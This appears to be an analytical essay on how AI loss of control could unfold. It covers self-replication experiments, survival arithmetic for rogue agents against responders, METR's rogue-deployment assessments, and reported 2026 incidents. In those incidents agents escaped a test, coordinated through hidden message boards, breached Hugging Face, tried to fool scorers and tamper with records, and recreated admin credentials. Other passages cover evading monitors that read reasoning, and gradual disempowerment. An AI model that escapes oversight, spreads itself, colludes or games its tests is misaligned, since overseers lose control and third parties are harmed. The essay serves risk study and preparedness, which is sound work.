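Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested breaking in and copying together by telling an agent on one machine to break into a second, find login details there and install a working model. The second machine ran a website with one fairly simple security flaw of a common type. The agent had to find the flaw and choose how to exploit it. A run counted as a success once the new copy answered requests.

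The Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. The Claude models could not reach their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The percentages below leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Gained administrator rights | Copied the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
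| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Opus 4 already broke in every time. Over the next nine months, later models learned to do the tasks that had been the weak point in the chain: moving a very large file, installing the server software and getting it to start. This is ordinary system administration, where error messages give quick feedback and a failed try does little harm. AISI found models weak at this kind of work in 2025.

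When the open-weight models failed after breaking in, Air and colleagues mostly blamed transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of room for their working history. Better supporting software could prevent many of these failures. Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, noticed that the Qwen weights were publicly available and downloaded them instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested it. This took a little initiative, but each step was routine.

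Copies could also make further copies. In a single demonstration run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different type of flaw each time. The run took 2 hours and 41 minutes and needed no human help after the first instruction. In repeated laboratory tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9 percent for the second copy in a chain and 6 percent for the third.

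All of these targets were much easier to break into than a typical company server. They had no firewall for web traffic, no intrusion detection and no limit on repeated requests, and they stored login details where an intruder could read them. The researchers also gave the agent each target's address and made sure the target had chips that could run the model. Few servers on the internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones that are also vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, though they did not test this.

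### Copies that do not improve

An exact copy has every weakness of the original. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model spreading by copying its file cannot evolve, because selection has no differences between copies to act on.

Hintze examined whether a model could train its offspring instead, which would introduce variation. Five of nine leading models wrote a short program that trains a tiny model to reproduce the program, and the offspring could do the same again. But these tiny models have learned nothing except their own code. Hintze also had a real LLM, one of the smallest available, teach its successor. This took billions of words or word fragments and days of computing, and passed on only part of the parent's knowledge. Hintze considers the method technically and economically infeasible for large models for now.

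Copies could still improve in other ways, for example by sharing notes or switching to a newer open-weight model. Hintze also mentions fine-tuning a copy (giving it limited further training) but did not test this.

### Identity checks

Banks and some other companies must verify a customer's identity before opening an account. Agents had trouble with these know-your-customer checks in RepliBench. The checks may require an identity document, a face on camera or a bank account in the same name, none of which an agent has. An unfamiliar check is also harder to work out because a rejected applicant often gets no explanation, a failed attempt may block further ones, and the company can change its procedure whenever it suspects fraud.

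It is unclear whether current models can pass these identity checks. AISI includes them in its replication tasks but doesn't score them separately, and neither Air and colleagues nor Hintze tested them. The large overall gains since 2023 may or may not include progress on identity checks.

An agent may not need to pass identity checks, however. The agents that Air and colleagues tested never opened an account, because they took over machines that already had an owner. An agent might also use a stolen account, find a seller who doesn't check, or pay a person to apply. Identity checks therefore protect against renting, which draws less attention, and push the agent toward theft. The agent can still get computing that way, but the owner of a stolen server may notice.

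### What it costs to keep going

A small model is cheap to run. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the single chip Qwen3.6-27B needs costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $720 to $1,440 for 30 days. Qwen3.5-122B needs two better chips, which cost $5 to $8 an hour in total, or $3,600 to $5,760 for 30 days. An agent with $1,000 of stolen money could keep the smaller model running for three to six weeks.

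A rogue agent may find it hard to pay for its computing through honest work, because anyone can run the same open-weight model and sell the same work. Competition should push the price of that work toward the cost of computing, and a rogue agent has the extra expense of hiding. Suppose a copy costs $1.50 an hour to run and earns $2 an hour. It saves $12 a day, so it needs 21 days to save a week's rent for a second copy. If competitors push its earnings down to $1.60 an hour, it needs 105 days. An agent with skills or contacts that others lack could earn more, but it would probably have to improvise to find such a niche.

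Theft changes the arithmetic. A population of agents on stolen servers grows if each copy makes more than one further copy before the owner finds it:

suitable servers found per day × chance of success at each × days until discovery > 1

Suppose each copy runs for ten days before it is discovered, the median time that Air and colleagues cite for companies to detect an intrusion. Suppose it also finds one suitable server every two days, a figure invented for this example, so it gets five chances to copy itself. At Qwen3.5-122B's 19 percent success rate, each copy leaves 0.95 successors on average, and the population slowly dies out. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33 percent, it leaves 1.65, and after ten generations there are about 150 times as many copies. Real servers would be harder to take over, and owners would become more alert. But the example shows how a moderate gain in practiced skill, with no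 gain in novelty-handling, could make a shrinking population grow.

### Reasons for doubt

Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" in their review because its two studies conflict. In the study by Pan and colleagues, an AI agent copied itself to another machine. Uuk and colleagues count the other study, RepliBench, as evidence against the ability because models fell short on the full range of tasks.

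The two results conflict less than the rating suggests, because the tests covered different tasks. Pan and colleagues gave their agent direct access to the destination, and one Qwen model then succeeded in copying itself 70 percent of the time. RepliBench also covered getting money, passing checks and staying in place. In 2025 models could apparently do the copying but not all of these other steps. Air and colleagues have since added a simple break-in, but nobody has published a test of the whole sequence under realistic conditions.

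The length of the task is another reason for doubt. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems struggled with "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows". Opus 4.6 recovered from errors well enough in the experiment by Air and colleagues, but each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make. A rogue agent would have to manage accounts, servers and payments for weeks, and small mistakes could accumulate.

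Hintze also disagrees with Air and colleagues about how conspicuous this phase would be. Hintze expects a current model spreading covertly to be easy to detect because of its size. Air and colleagues accept that large file transfers and busy chips leave traces, but note that companies working with AI produce the same traces all the time. Both are probably right about different victims, since a large model suddenly running on a hospital's server would look odd, while one more model in an AI company's data center might not.

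A model that can replicate won't necessarily try to. AISI had seen no model attempt it spontaneously by late 2025. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested attempted it, but the researchers had given them access to a computer cluster and put them under operational pressure.

### Agents on the live internet

Tests like these never settle whether the skills carry over to real systems. Two sets of events in 2026 accidentally provided some evidence, though no model tried to copy itself in either.

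AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

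In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found and used accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind.

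Most of this is a familiar kind of fraud. Scammers have long used false identities and invented supporters, and LLMs write convincing messages easily. The case also shows that an agent can set up several online identities where a service asks for little proof, though that is much easier than passing a bank's checks. The agent did improvise a little when someone publicly challenged its code. It edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

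The runs are weak evidence about what agents would do elsewhere. AISI had misconfigured some tasks, leading the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although similar behavior occurred in runs without this error. The institute could not determine to what extent the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and it found no resulting harm. It warned, however, that several attempts nearly succeeded and were stopped by an alert person, not a technical barrier.

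Anthropic disclosed the other events on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In three incidents, a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and broke into a real organization's systems. A configuration error made this possible, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which were affected, according to Lowenstein's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*.

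The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. The breaches are unusually informative about practiced skill because the models treated real companies as another exercise, and the methods they had learned still worked. In Boult and colleagues' terms, the move from a simulated target to a real one was a novelty that the models ignored and that made little difference to the right response.

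The organizations may not have been hard targets. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) adds that two of the three had not noticed the intrusion, which went back to April in the earliest case. Six runs out of 141,006 is not a success rate, since the tests were not meant to reach real systems. But the breaches do establish that an agent doing only what it practiced can break into some real organizations.

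### How much of the start is familiar work

For an agent running on an open-weight model, nearly all the work of copying itself and paying for computing is familiar. The weights are public, the best current agents can install them routinely, and petty fraud could cover the rent for a small model. Breaking into a poorly protected server is also familiar work. Finding enough servers with the right chips is a real obstacle, but it mostly takes searching, which an agent can do patiently and in many places at once. An agent that nobody has noticed can also fail many times and keep trying. It can avoid every step on this route that calls for novelty-handling, so the claim that every route to losing control has an unavoidable step of that kind would have to rest on what happens after somebody starts looking for the agent.

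Getting started is harder for the most capable closed models. Stealing their weights from a well-guarded developer could require a new method of attack, and the thief would then need enough specialized hardware to run them. AI agents can now use new methods of attack. An OpenAI agent exploited a previously unknown flaw to break out of its test environment before the attack on Hugging Face in July. But breaking out of a test environment does not require stealing the weights, and there is no public record of a frontier model escaping with its weights outside an experiment.

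## Rogue agents staying in operation while responders adapt

Once people start looking for a rogue agent, they react to what it does. A method can stop working because its success drew their attention. Whether the agent then has to improvise depends on what the responders do, how many copies of the agent each countermeasure reaches, and whether the agent has other methods ready.

### One round of the contest

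A round starts with detection. The owner of a stolen server may notice unusual traffic, a cloud provider's fraud team may question a payment, or someone the agent tried to deceive may report it. Until then, nobody has changed any defenses in response to the agent, so it faces only obstacles that already existed.

The responders then choose a countermeasure. They can wipe a server, which removes one copy, or fix the flaw that let the agent in, which also hinders copies that nobody has found. If they capture a copy, they can study its notes and tools to predict what the other copies will do.

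Next, like Langley's underwater vehicle, the agent must notice the change and work out the cause, which can be hard because a blocked connection often looks like an ordinary fault. It can then move to another machine, switch to a different method it already knows, or invent a new one. The responders watch the result and choose their next countermeasure.

An agent with enough copies and enough known methods can get through many rounds without inventing anything.

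| Countermeasure | Prepared answer | When the agent needs something new |
|---|---|---|
| An owner wipes one server | Copies elsewhere carry on | Hardly ever |
| Software makers fix a flaw the agent uses | Another known flaw | When no known flaw works any longer |
| Providers close its accounts | Spare accounts | When all providers adopt a check it can't pass |
| Responders predict its next move | A random choice among prepared methods | When they block all of those methods |
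| Authorities shut down a whole network | Waiting | When the shutdown lasts and the agent has nowhere else to run |

The random choice works for the same reason as a minimax strategy in a game, and it fails once responders change the available moves.

An agent can also try to avoid the contest with responders by staying hidden. A copy is hardest to detect when it does nothing, but then it earns no money, doesn't spread and affects no one. A few inactive copies on forgotten machines hardly amount to loss of control, unless they can become active again later. An agent that wants to achieve something has to accept some risk of detection.

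### Illustration: the chance of surviving many rounds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent survives each countermeasure with probability 0.9. It then survives 20 countermeasures with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. To have an even chance of surviving all 20, it would have to survive each one with probability 0.966.

Copies help a great deal if they are independent. With ten copies, the chance that at least one survives all 20 countermeasures is

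1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 0.73.

But if the copies share every weakness, ten are no safer than one. Even a small shared weakness matters. Suppose each countermeasure has a 5 percent chance of stopping every copy at once, and otherwise affects the copies independently, so that each copy still survives a round with probability 0.9. The chance that at least one of ten copies survives 20 rounds is then only about 0.35. More copies barely help, because the chance of avoiding a shared failure for that long is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

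So far, nothing replaces the copies that the agent loses. Now suppose the population grows by 20 percent per period before responders remove a share r of it. The population changes by a factor of

1.2 × (1 − r),

which is below 1 if r is greater than 1 − 1/1.2, or 16.7 percent. If responders remove 10 percent per period, the population still grows by 8 percent. If they remove 25 percent, it shrinks by 10 percent, but 1,000 copies would take about 66 periods to fall below one. With periods of a week, responders would have to keep up the effort for more than a year.

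A population of rogue agents that spreads fast enough can persist without learning anything new, using the same method each time, provided responders only remove copies one at a time. Once responders block that method, the population stops growing and the agents need another way to spread.

An average survival rate can also hide large differences between countermeasures. Suppose 17 of the 20 countermeasures are routine, and the agent survives each with probability 0.99, while the other three require improvisation, and it survives each of those with probability 0.5. Its chance of surviving all 20 is about 0.11, almost the same as before. But if responders never use the three difficult countermeasures, its chance is 0.84.

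### What Conficker's code did and what its operators did

Malware with no intelligence has survived for years while responders adapted to it. Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself), appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines. It got in through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, so at first it depended on people not having installed the fix.

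Each day Conficker's code calculated 250 internet addresses from the date, and infected machines checked them for instructions. Its operators had to register only one address to reach the whole network. Security companies and the organizations that manage internet names calculated the same list and registered the addresses first.

In March 2009 the operators released a version of Conficker that calculated 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 national and other domains, so the responders had to win the cooperation of registries all over the world. This version also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. The operators also followed technical news closely. Conficker used a brand-new piece of cryptographic code that contained an error, and soon after the code's designers corrected it, the next version of the worm included the correction.

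The worm only did what it was programmed to do, which was to spread, calculate addresses, block access to security websites and wait. People did the adapting, by working out what the responders were doing and changing the code.

Conficker's operators abandoned the network, but researchers at Delft University of Technology still found nearly a million infected machines six years after responders had taken over the addresses. The machines stayed infected mostly because nobody cleaned them. Conficker's code therefore persisted without novelty-handling, but the network remained useful to criminals only as long as people improvised to maintain it.

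Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver other malware, shows how much human operators can add to what malware does on its own. In January 2021, police from several countries seized its servers, which they later used to remove the software from victims' machines. The code could not counter this, but by November people had rebuilt the network, partly through machines that another criminal group had already infected.

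A rogue LLM agent would have to do the work of both the worm and its operators. Much of the operators' work on Conficker was not very original. They greatly increased the number of domain names the worm generated each day and added direct connections between machines, as file-sharing programs had done for years, and they had weeks to do it. A good coding agent of 2026 could probably write such an update. Working out which update would defeat the responders' plan may be harder, since the agent would have to predict the actions of people it can't observe.

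An LLM agent would also be less able to survive through neglect. Conficker ran unnoticed on ordinary office computers, but a capable LLM needs expensive chips, and somebody is usually paying for those and wants to use them.

### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses how well AI agents could do this inside the companies that build them. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, those models' raw reasoning, and unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored AI agents.

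METR asked whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", its term for a group of rogue agents. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, specifies that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

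These limits match the pattern of the agents' skills. The agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when they could easily check their progress, as in finding software flaws. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modeling adversaries. All three are important in a contest with responders, but agents get poor feedback on them. For example, an agent that hides badly may not find out until the responders have acted.

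METR also tested Anthropic's defenses by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but planned these attacks in private notes. Monitors with access to those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR judged that fooling monitors that read this reasoning would be very hard for them. This especially disadvantages an agent that needs to improvise, because it has to write out more reasoning where the company can read it than it would for a routine action. But the protection disappears if the agent escapes to a server where nobody reads its reasoning.

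This conclusion therefore applies mainly to agents on computers that their developer controls. An open-weight model on stolen servers in several countries would face weaker monitoring, and no single company could switch it off. It would also have much less computing power than an agent hidden inside a leading AI company.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its process. Companies could withdraw without public notice and redact unpublished information. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions, but they describe the models of one month in early 2026. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

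A later METR review is too narrow to serve as that repeat. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a report Anthropic wrote about itself in August. Anthropic could veto publication, though it requested no redactions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among these 198.

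The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access, but they could download software packages from Artifactory, an internal storage system. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another there, and by the end of the month they had also used it to reach the internet.

A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. OpenAI's staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognized that agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory, but the on-call team advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

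Heavy use by the agents then crashed Artifactory on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator rights. It took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had used and rebuilt the system, which erased their messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July.

By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and had a new message board. They got past the network controls through a different, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, and they stored messages in a different way. This is the clearest case so far of AI agents overcoming a countermeasure people had taken against earlier agents' behavior.

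Using the flaw took some novelty-handling, since nobody had published it. But the agents had relevant practice. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Part of its training took place while the earlier message board was in use, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. So the idea of contacting other agents through shared software was already familiar, though the method was new. The agents' situation also stayed fairly stable, because OpenAI did not discover the new board until 20 July.

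*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 agent transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to learn how ExploitGym was scored.

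On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, and it posted them on the board. The next day the agents found ways to read files on Hugging Face's servers and then run commands on them. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator access to several groups of servers.

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped. One difference is that the worm could not change after its release, whereas the July agents could examine an obstacle and look for a way around it. The worm's author, Robert Morris, had anticipated that administrators might make a clean machine pretend to be infected, so he programmed the worm to ignore signs of an existing infection one time in seven. As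 a result, copies piled up until computers slowed down and people noticed. Programmers analyzed the worm and distributed fixes within days.

### How the agents reacted when something stopped them

Hugging Face's systems rejected some of the agents' requests as bot traffic because they came from OpenAI's servers. The agents looked for workarounds and sent some requests through a machine they had already taken over elsewhere. Human attackers often use this technique, and the rejections made it clear to the agents that they needed it.

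The agents were also good at replacing losses, so an approach could continue after any one agent's run ended. The agent that had set up the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger remaining budget. That successor assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents took risks that would probably ruin their own chance of passing the test so that the rest could learn from the result.

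The agents' judgment about their opponents was much worse. Within hours, they discovered how to calculate the data that would prove success in any task. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a result obtained this way. They spent days trying to fool the scorer and tamper with records of their actions. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have just submitted the data. They also did little to hide their reasoning, although a scorer with full access to their transcripts could have read that too.

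About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked command results, but the investigators found only obvious, small-scale tests of this technique. When the agents reasoned about it, they always considered the automated scorer, not human investigators. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how well the agents could have hidden from people if they had tried.

The agents faced Hugging Face's own responders only briefly. Around 01:30 on 12 July, before the responders had acted, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect an external process killed them. All eleven agents they identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. Activity dropped sharply, much as in the illustration where copies share a weakness.

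Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One agent guessed that the resulting error came from maintenance or heavy traffic and decided to wait. Another noticed that a credential had expired, considered creating a new one, and also decided to wait. A third reported on the board that its credential and its line of attack no longer worked. None of these reactions shows an agent working out what the responders were doing and finding a way to counter it.

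But these agents had lost their coordinators and may have had little reason left to continue, since the attack had not revealed how the test was scored. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. An agent trying to survive might have reacted very differently.

### The second shutdown

The struggle with the agents lasted longer on OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and software that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to create new administrator credentials. They did not have to rediscover the original flaw, so what the earlier agents had improvised was routine work for them. Wiping individual agents would not have prevented this, because the keys and software were in shared storage.

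An alert that day finally led to a full response. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff shut down six processes that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere and cut off network access. By 23 July they had reported the whole family of research models shut down, and on 25 July they stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July they found one more version from the family still running and shut it down.

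That sequence broadly fits METR's assessment from the spring. Agents could operate on a large scale while nobody was looking closely, and they could get around a narrow fix. They did not withstand a high-priority effort to shut them down, although it took more than a week even on computers that OpenAI controlled. If the agents had copied their weights to other companies' servers, OpenAI could not have ended the incident by shutting down its own models.

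The published account also has gaps. Wijk and colleagues studied events only up to 13 July, so they did not examine the second shutdown. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI's report covers the later events, but in it the company describes its own mistakes.

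### Responders have to improvise too

The responders also struggled with unfamiliar situations. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw agents communicating through a storage system but did not grasp how serious it was. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI took three more days to find evidence that its own agents might be responsible. The two companies connected the agents to the intrusion when they compared stolen credentials.

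Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes another surprise, which came when the company's security team tried to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models it tried refused because the material contained real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

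This kind of preparation lets responders improvise less, just as rehearsal does for an agent. OpenAI has since adopted a rule for its most serious alerts: if the people on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June the staff had to judge something they had never seen before. Under the new rule, their uncertainty would be a reason to stop. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it is judging in hindsight, about a known attack.

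For larger incidents, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes two types of response. If control fails by accident, for example because many automated systems interact too fast for people to follow, prepared circuit breakers can stop the process, much as stock exchanges halt trading. An AI that works against responders requires a planned series of increasingly strong measures, because it may adapt to each one.

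Gruetzemacher's measures target things an AI needs, such as data centers, networks and electricity. Responders who cut the power to a data center don't need to guess what the AI inside is planning, so the outcome depends much less on who improvises better. Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing the threat from removing it. If responders restore the network while dormant copies remain, they may have to start again, as OpenAI did when it restarted its tests after rebuilding Artifactory.

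The main difficulty with such measures is the damage they would do. At the top of Gruetzemacher's scale, authorities shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent human extinction. Nobody would do that to remove a few agents running on stolen servers. A small rogue agent might therefore survive without outwitting anyone, because removing its last copies would do more harm than leaving them alone. To become a serious threat it would have to grow, which would give responders more reason to act and more traces to follow.

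Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, but the response in July first went wrong there. Powerful measures don't help if the people authorized to use them don't recognize that an incident has begun.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines which abilities governments could use in time. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers, someone would have to detect it, an agency would have to take charge, and the authorities would need legal power over the companies that own the computers. The paper lists 65 government capabilities and rates 13 of them against scenarios from four areas: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks.

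They judged that, in the vast majority of cases, a government could not use the capability quickly enough without preparing it beforehand. Existing institutions could partly cope with biological and cyber crises, but they were less ready for loss of control and concentration of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. The calculation used for an agent's survival can also work against responders. If each of the 12 capabilities had an independent 90 percent chance of being ready, all of them would be ready only about 28 percent of the time.

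These ratings are tentative. The researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two of them rating each capability, and they call their results illustrative. Still, it is plausible that a government can't negotiate access to cloud providers or pass a new law while an agent is spreading.

Planners cannot anticipate everything. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease that could be spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was. They therefore recommend building capabilities useful in many different crises. In their pilot, the ability to contain an AI system already in use was decisive in about a third of the scenarios, more often than any other capability they rated.

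## Gradual accumulation of authority inside institutions

When an AI system works for a company or a government department, the institution pays for its servers, gives it access to records and money, and calls a technician when it stops working. A rogue agent would have to find its own computers and keep them while people tried to shut it down. If AI systems inside institutions gather enough authority, people could lose control without any struggle over it, which is the passive form of loss of control.

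### How delegation becomes hard to reverse

The process usually begins with routine work that an AI system does well or at least cheaply. Managers then hand over more of this work, until few people can still do it and taking it back would be too expensive.

The AI only needs to be good at familiar tasks in this scenario, because people respond to its competence by giving it more authority. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why they would keep doing so. A company that checks every AI decision will be slower than rivals that don't. Training a human expert takes years, whereas anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. Governments have further reasons, such as rivalry with other states and the appeal of administrators who never take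 bribes or build a political following.

Human skills can start to decline before AI can do the work, an effect Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects software to take over tax law within ten years will probably study something else, and a law firm that expects the same may stop training juniors. The resulting shortage of tax lawyers is then a reason to automate. An AI system that handles unusual cases badly could therefore gain authority partly because people overestimated it.

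### Three accounts of where it leads

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Police can count reported crimes every week, but unreported crimes are much harder to count. Machine learning works by trial and error against a score, so it will be better at reducing the number of reports, for example by discouraging people from complaining, than at preventing crime. Christiano expects similar problems with companies that pursue profit and with laws designed to look effective.

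For a while, people can notice these problems, choose better measures and ban particular abuses. But the systems eventually become too complex for people to correct without more AI, which again pursues something measurable. Meanwhile, people really are getting richer, and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that people have lost control.

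Clarke and Martin judge that this story requires "effectively nil" takeover capability, but they are referring only to the ability to seize power. The AI systems in the story are otherwise very capable, and they eventually manipulate consumers and bring regulators under their influence. Some of that would take novelty-handling, since regulators react. However, a company that can test millions of messages on its customers may learn to manipulate them mostly by searching for messages that work, with little insight into why they work.

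Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario driven by competition. Software first assists managers and then replaces them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade with one another and with robotic factories, until this "production web" can run without outside input. It sells people many cheap goods, so courts and regulators find it hard to show that anyone has been harmed. Eventually it uses up farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

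Critch tells several versions of the story, including one where managers lose their jobs first and another where engineers do, to show that the order of events hardly matters. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one member, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Shutting down one company's AI would likewise achieve little, because competitors would take over its business.

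It is less clear that competition alone would lead to Critch's ending. A company whose AI really served its shareholders could be just as automated and nearly as productive, and it would have no reason to destroy the air those shareholders breathe. The story also requires AI systems whose goals differ from what people intended, which Critch assumes.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from the economy to culture and the state, without assuming that any AI seeks power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. Governments pay for schools partly because they need productive taxpayers, and a ruler has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to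 them. A state that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used machines as police could be much less dependent on its citizens, and much less accountable to them, than oil states are.

Remedies in one area can cause problems in another. If the state gives everyone an income from AI profits, people escape poverty, but the state gains economic power over them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check.

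| Account | Main driver | What AI systems eventually do |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Pursuit of measurable goals | Raise scores, increasingly by manipulating people |
| Critch | Competition between companies | Run an economy without human input |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions no longer need people | Replace people in nearly every role |

The later stages of these scenarios demand much more from AI than the early ones. In an economy that runs without people, AI systems would have to repair breakdowns that nobody has seen before, so at least some of them would have to handle novelty well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) rates the AI competency behind gradual loss of control as "variable", which reflects this range.

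*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' account, and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. The objection is serious for how these accounts end, because if progress stopped at systems that do routine work well but handle surprises badly, people would keep many jobs and much of their influence. It is weaker for the early stages, because an institution can come to depend heavily on a system that does only routine work.

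### Illustration: an agency with 100,000 cases a month

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency receives 100,000 cases a month. Its AI system settles the 97,000 that resemble earlier cases and passes the other 3,000 to thirty caseworkers, who handle 100 each. The AI almost never has to improvise, because the caseworkers handle the unfamiliar cases.

At 100 cases per person a month, the agency would need 1,000 caseworkers to take back all the cases, 970 more than it has. Familiar cases are probably quicker than exceptions. If a caseworker could settle 300 familiar cases a month, about 323 people could handle those and 30 could handle the exceptions. The agency would then need about 353 caseworkers, still almost twelve times its present staff.

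Training them also takes time. Suppose each caseworker can train two recruits every six months, so that the staff triples in each round:

30 → 90 → 270 → 810 → 2,430

The agency passes 1,000 caseworkers only in the fourth round, which ends after two years. Until then, the experienced staff have less time for exceptions, and the AI still settles most of the cases.

Checking the AI's work is difficult too. Suppose it gets 1 percent of its cases wrong, or 970 a month. If checking a case takes as long as deciding it, checking a random 5 percent of the AI's decisions would occupy about 48 caseworkers, and the agency employs only 30. If a check takes a quarter as long, 12 caseworkers could do it. They would find about 48 of the 970 mistakes, which is enough to estimate the error rate but leaves most of the affected people without help.

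### Whether failures would cost AI systems their authority

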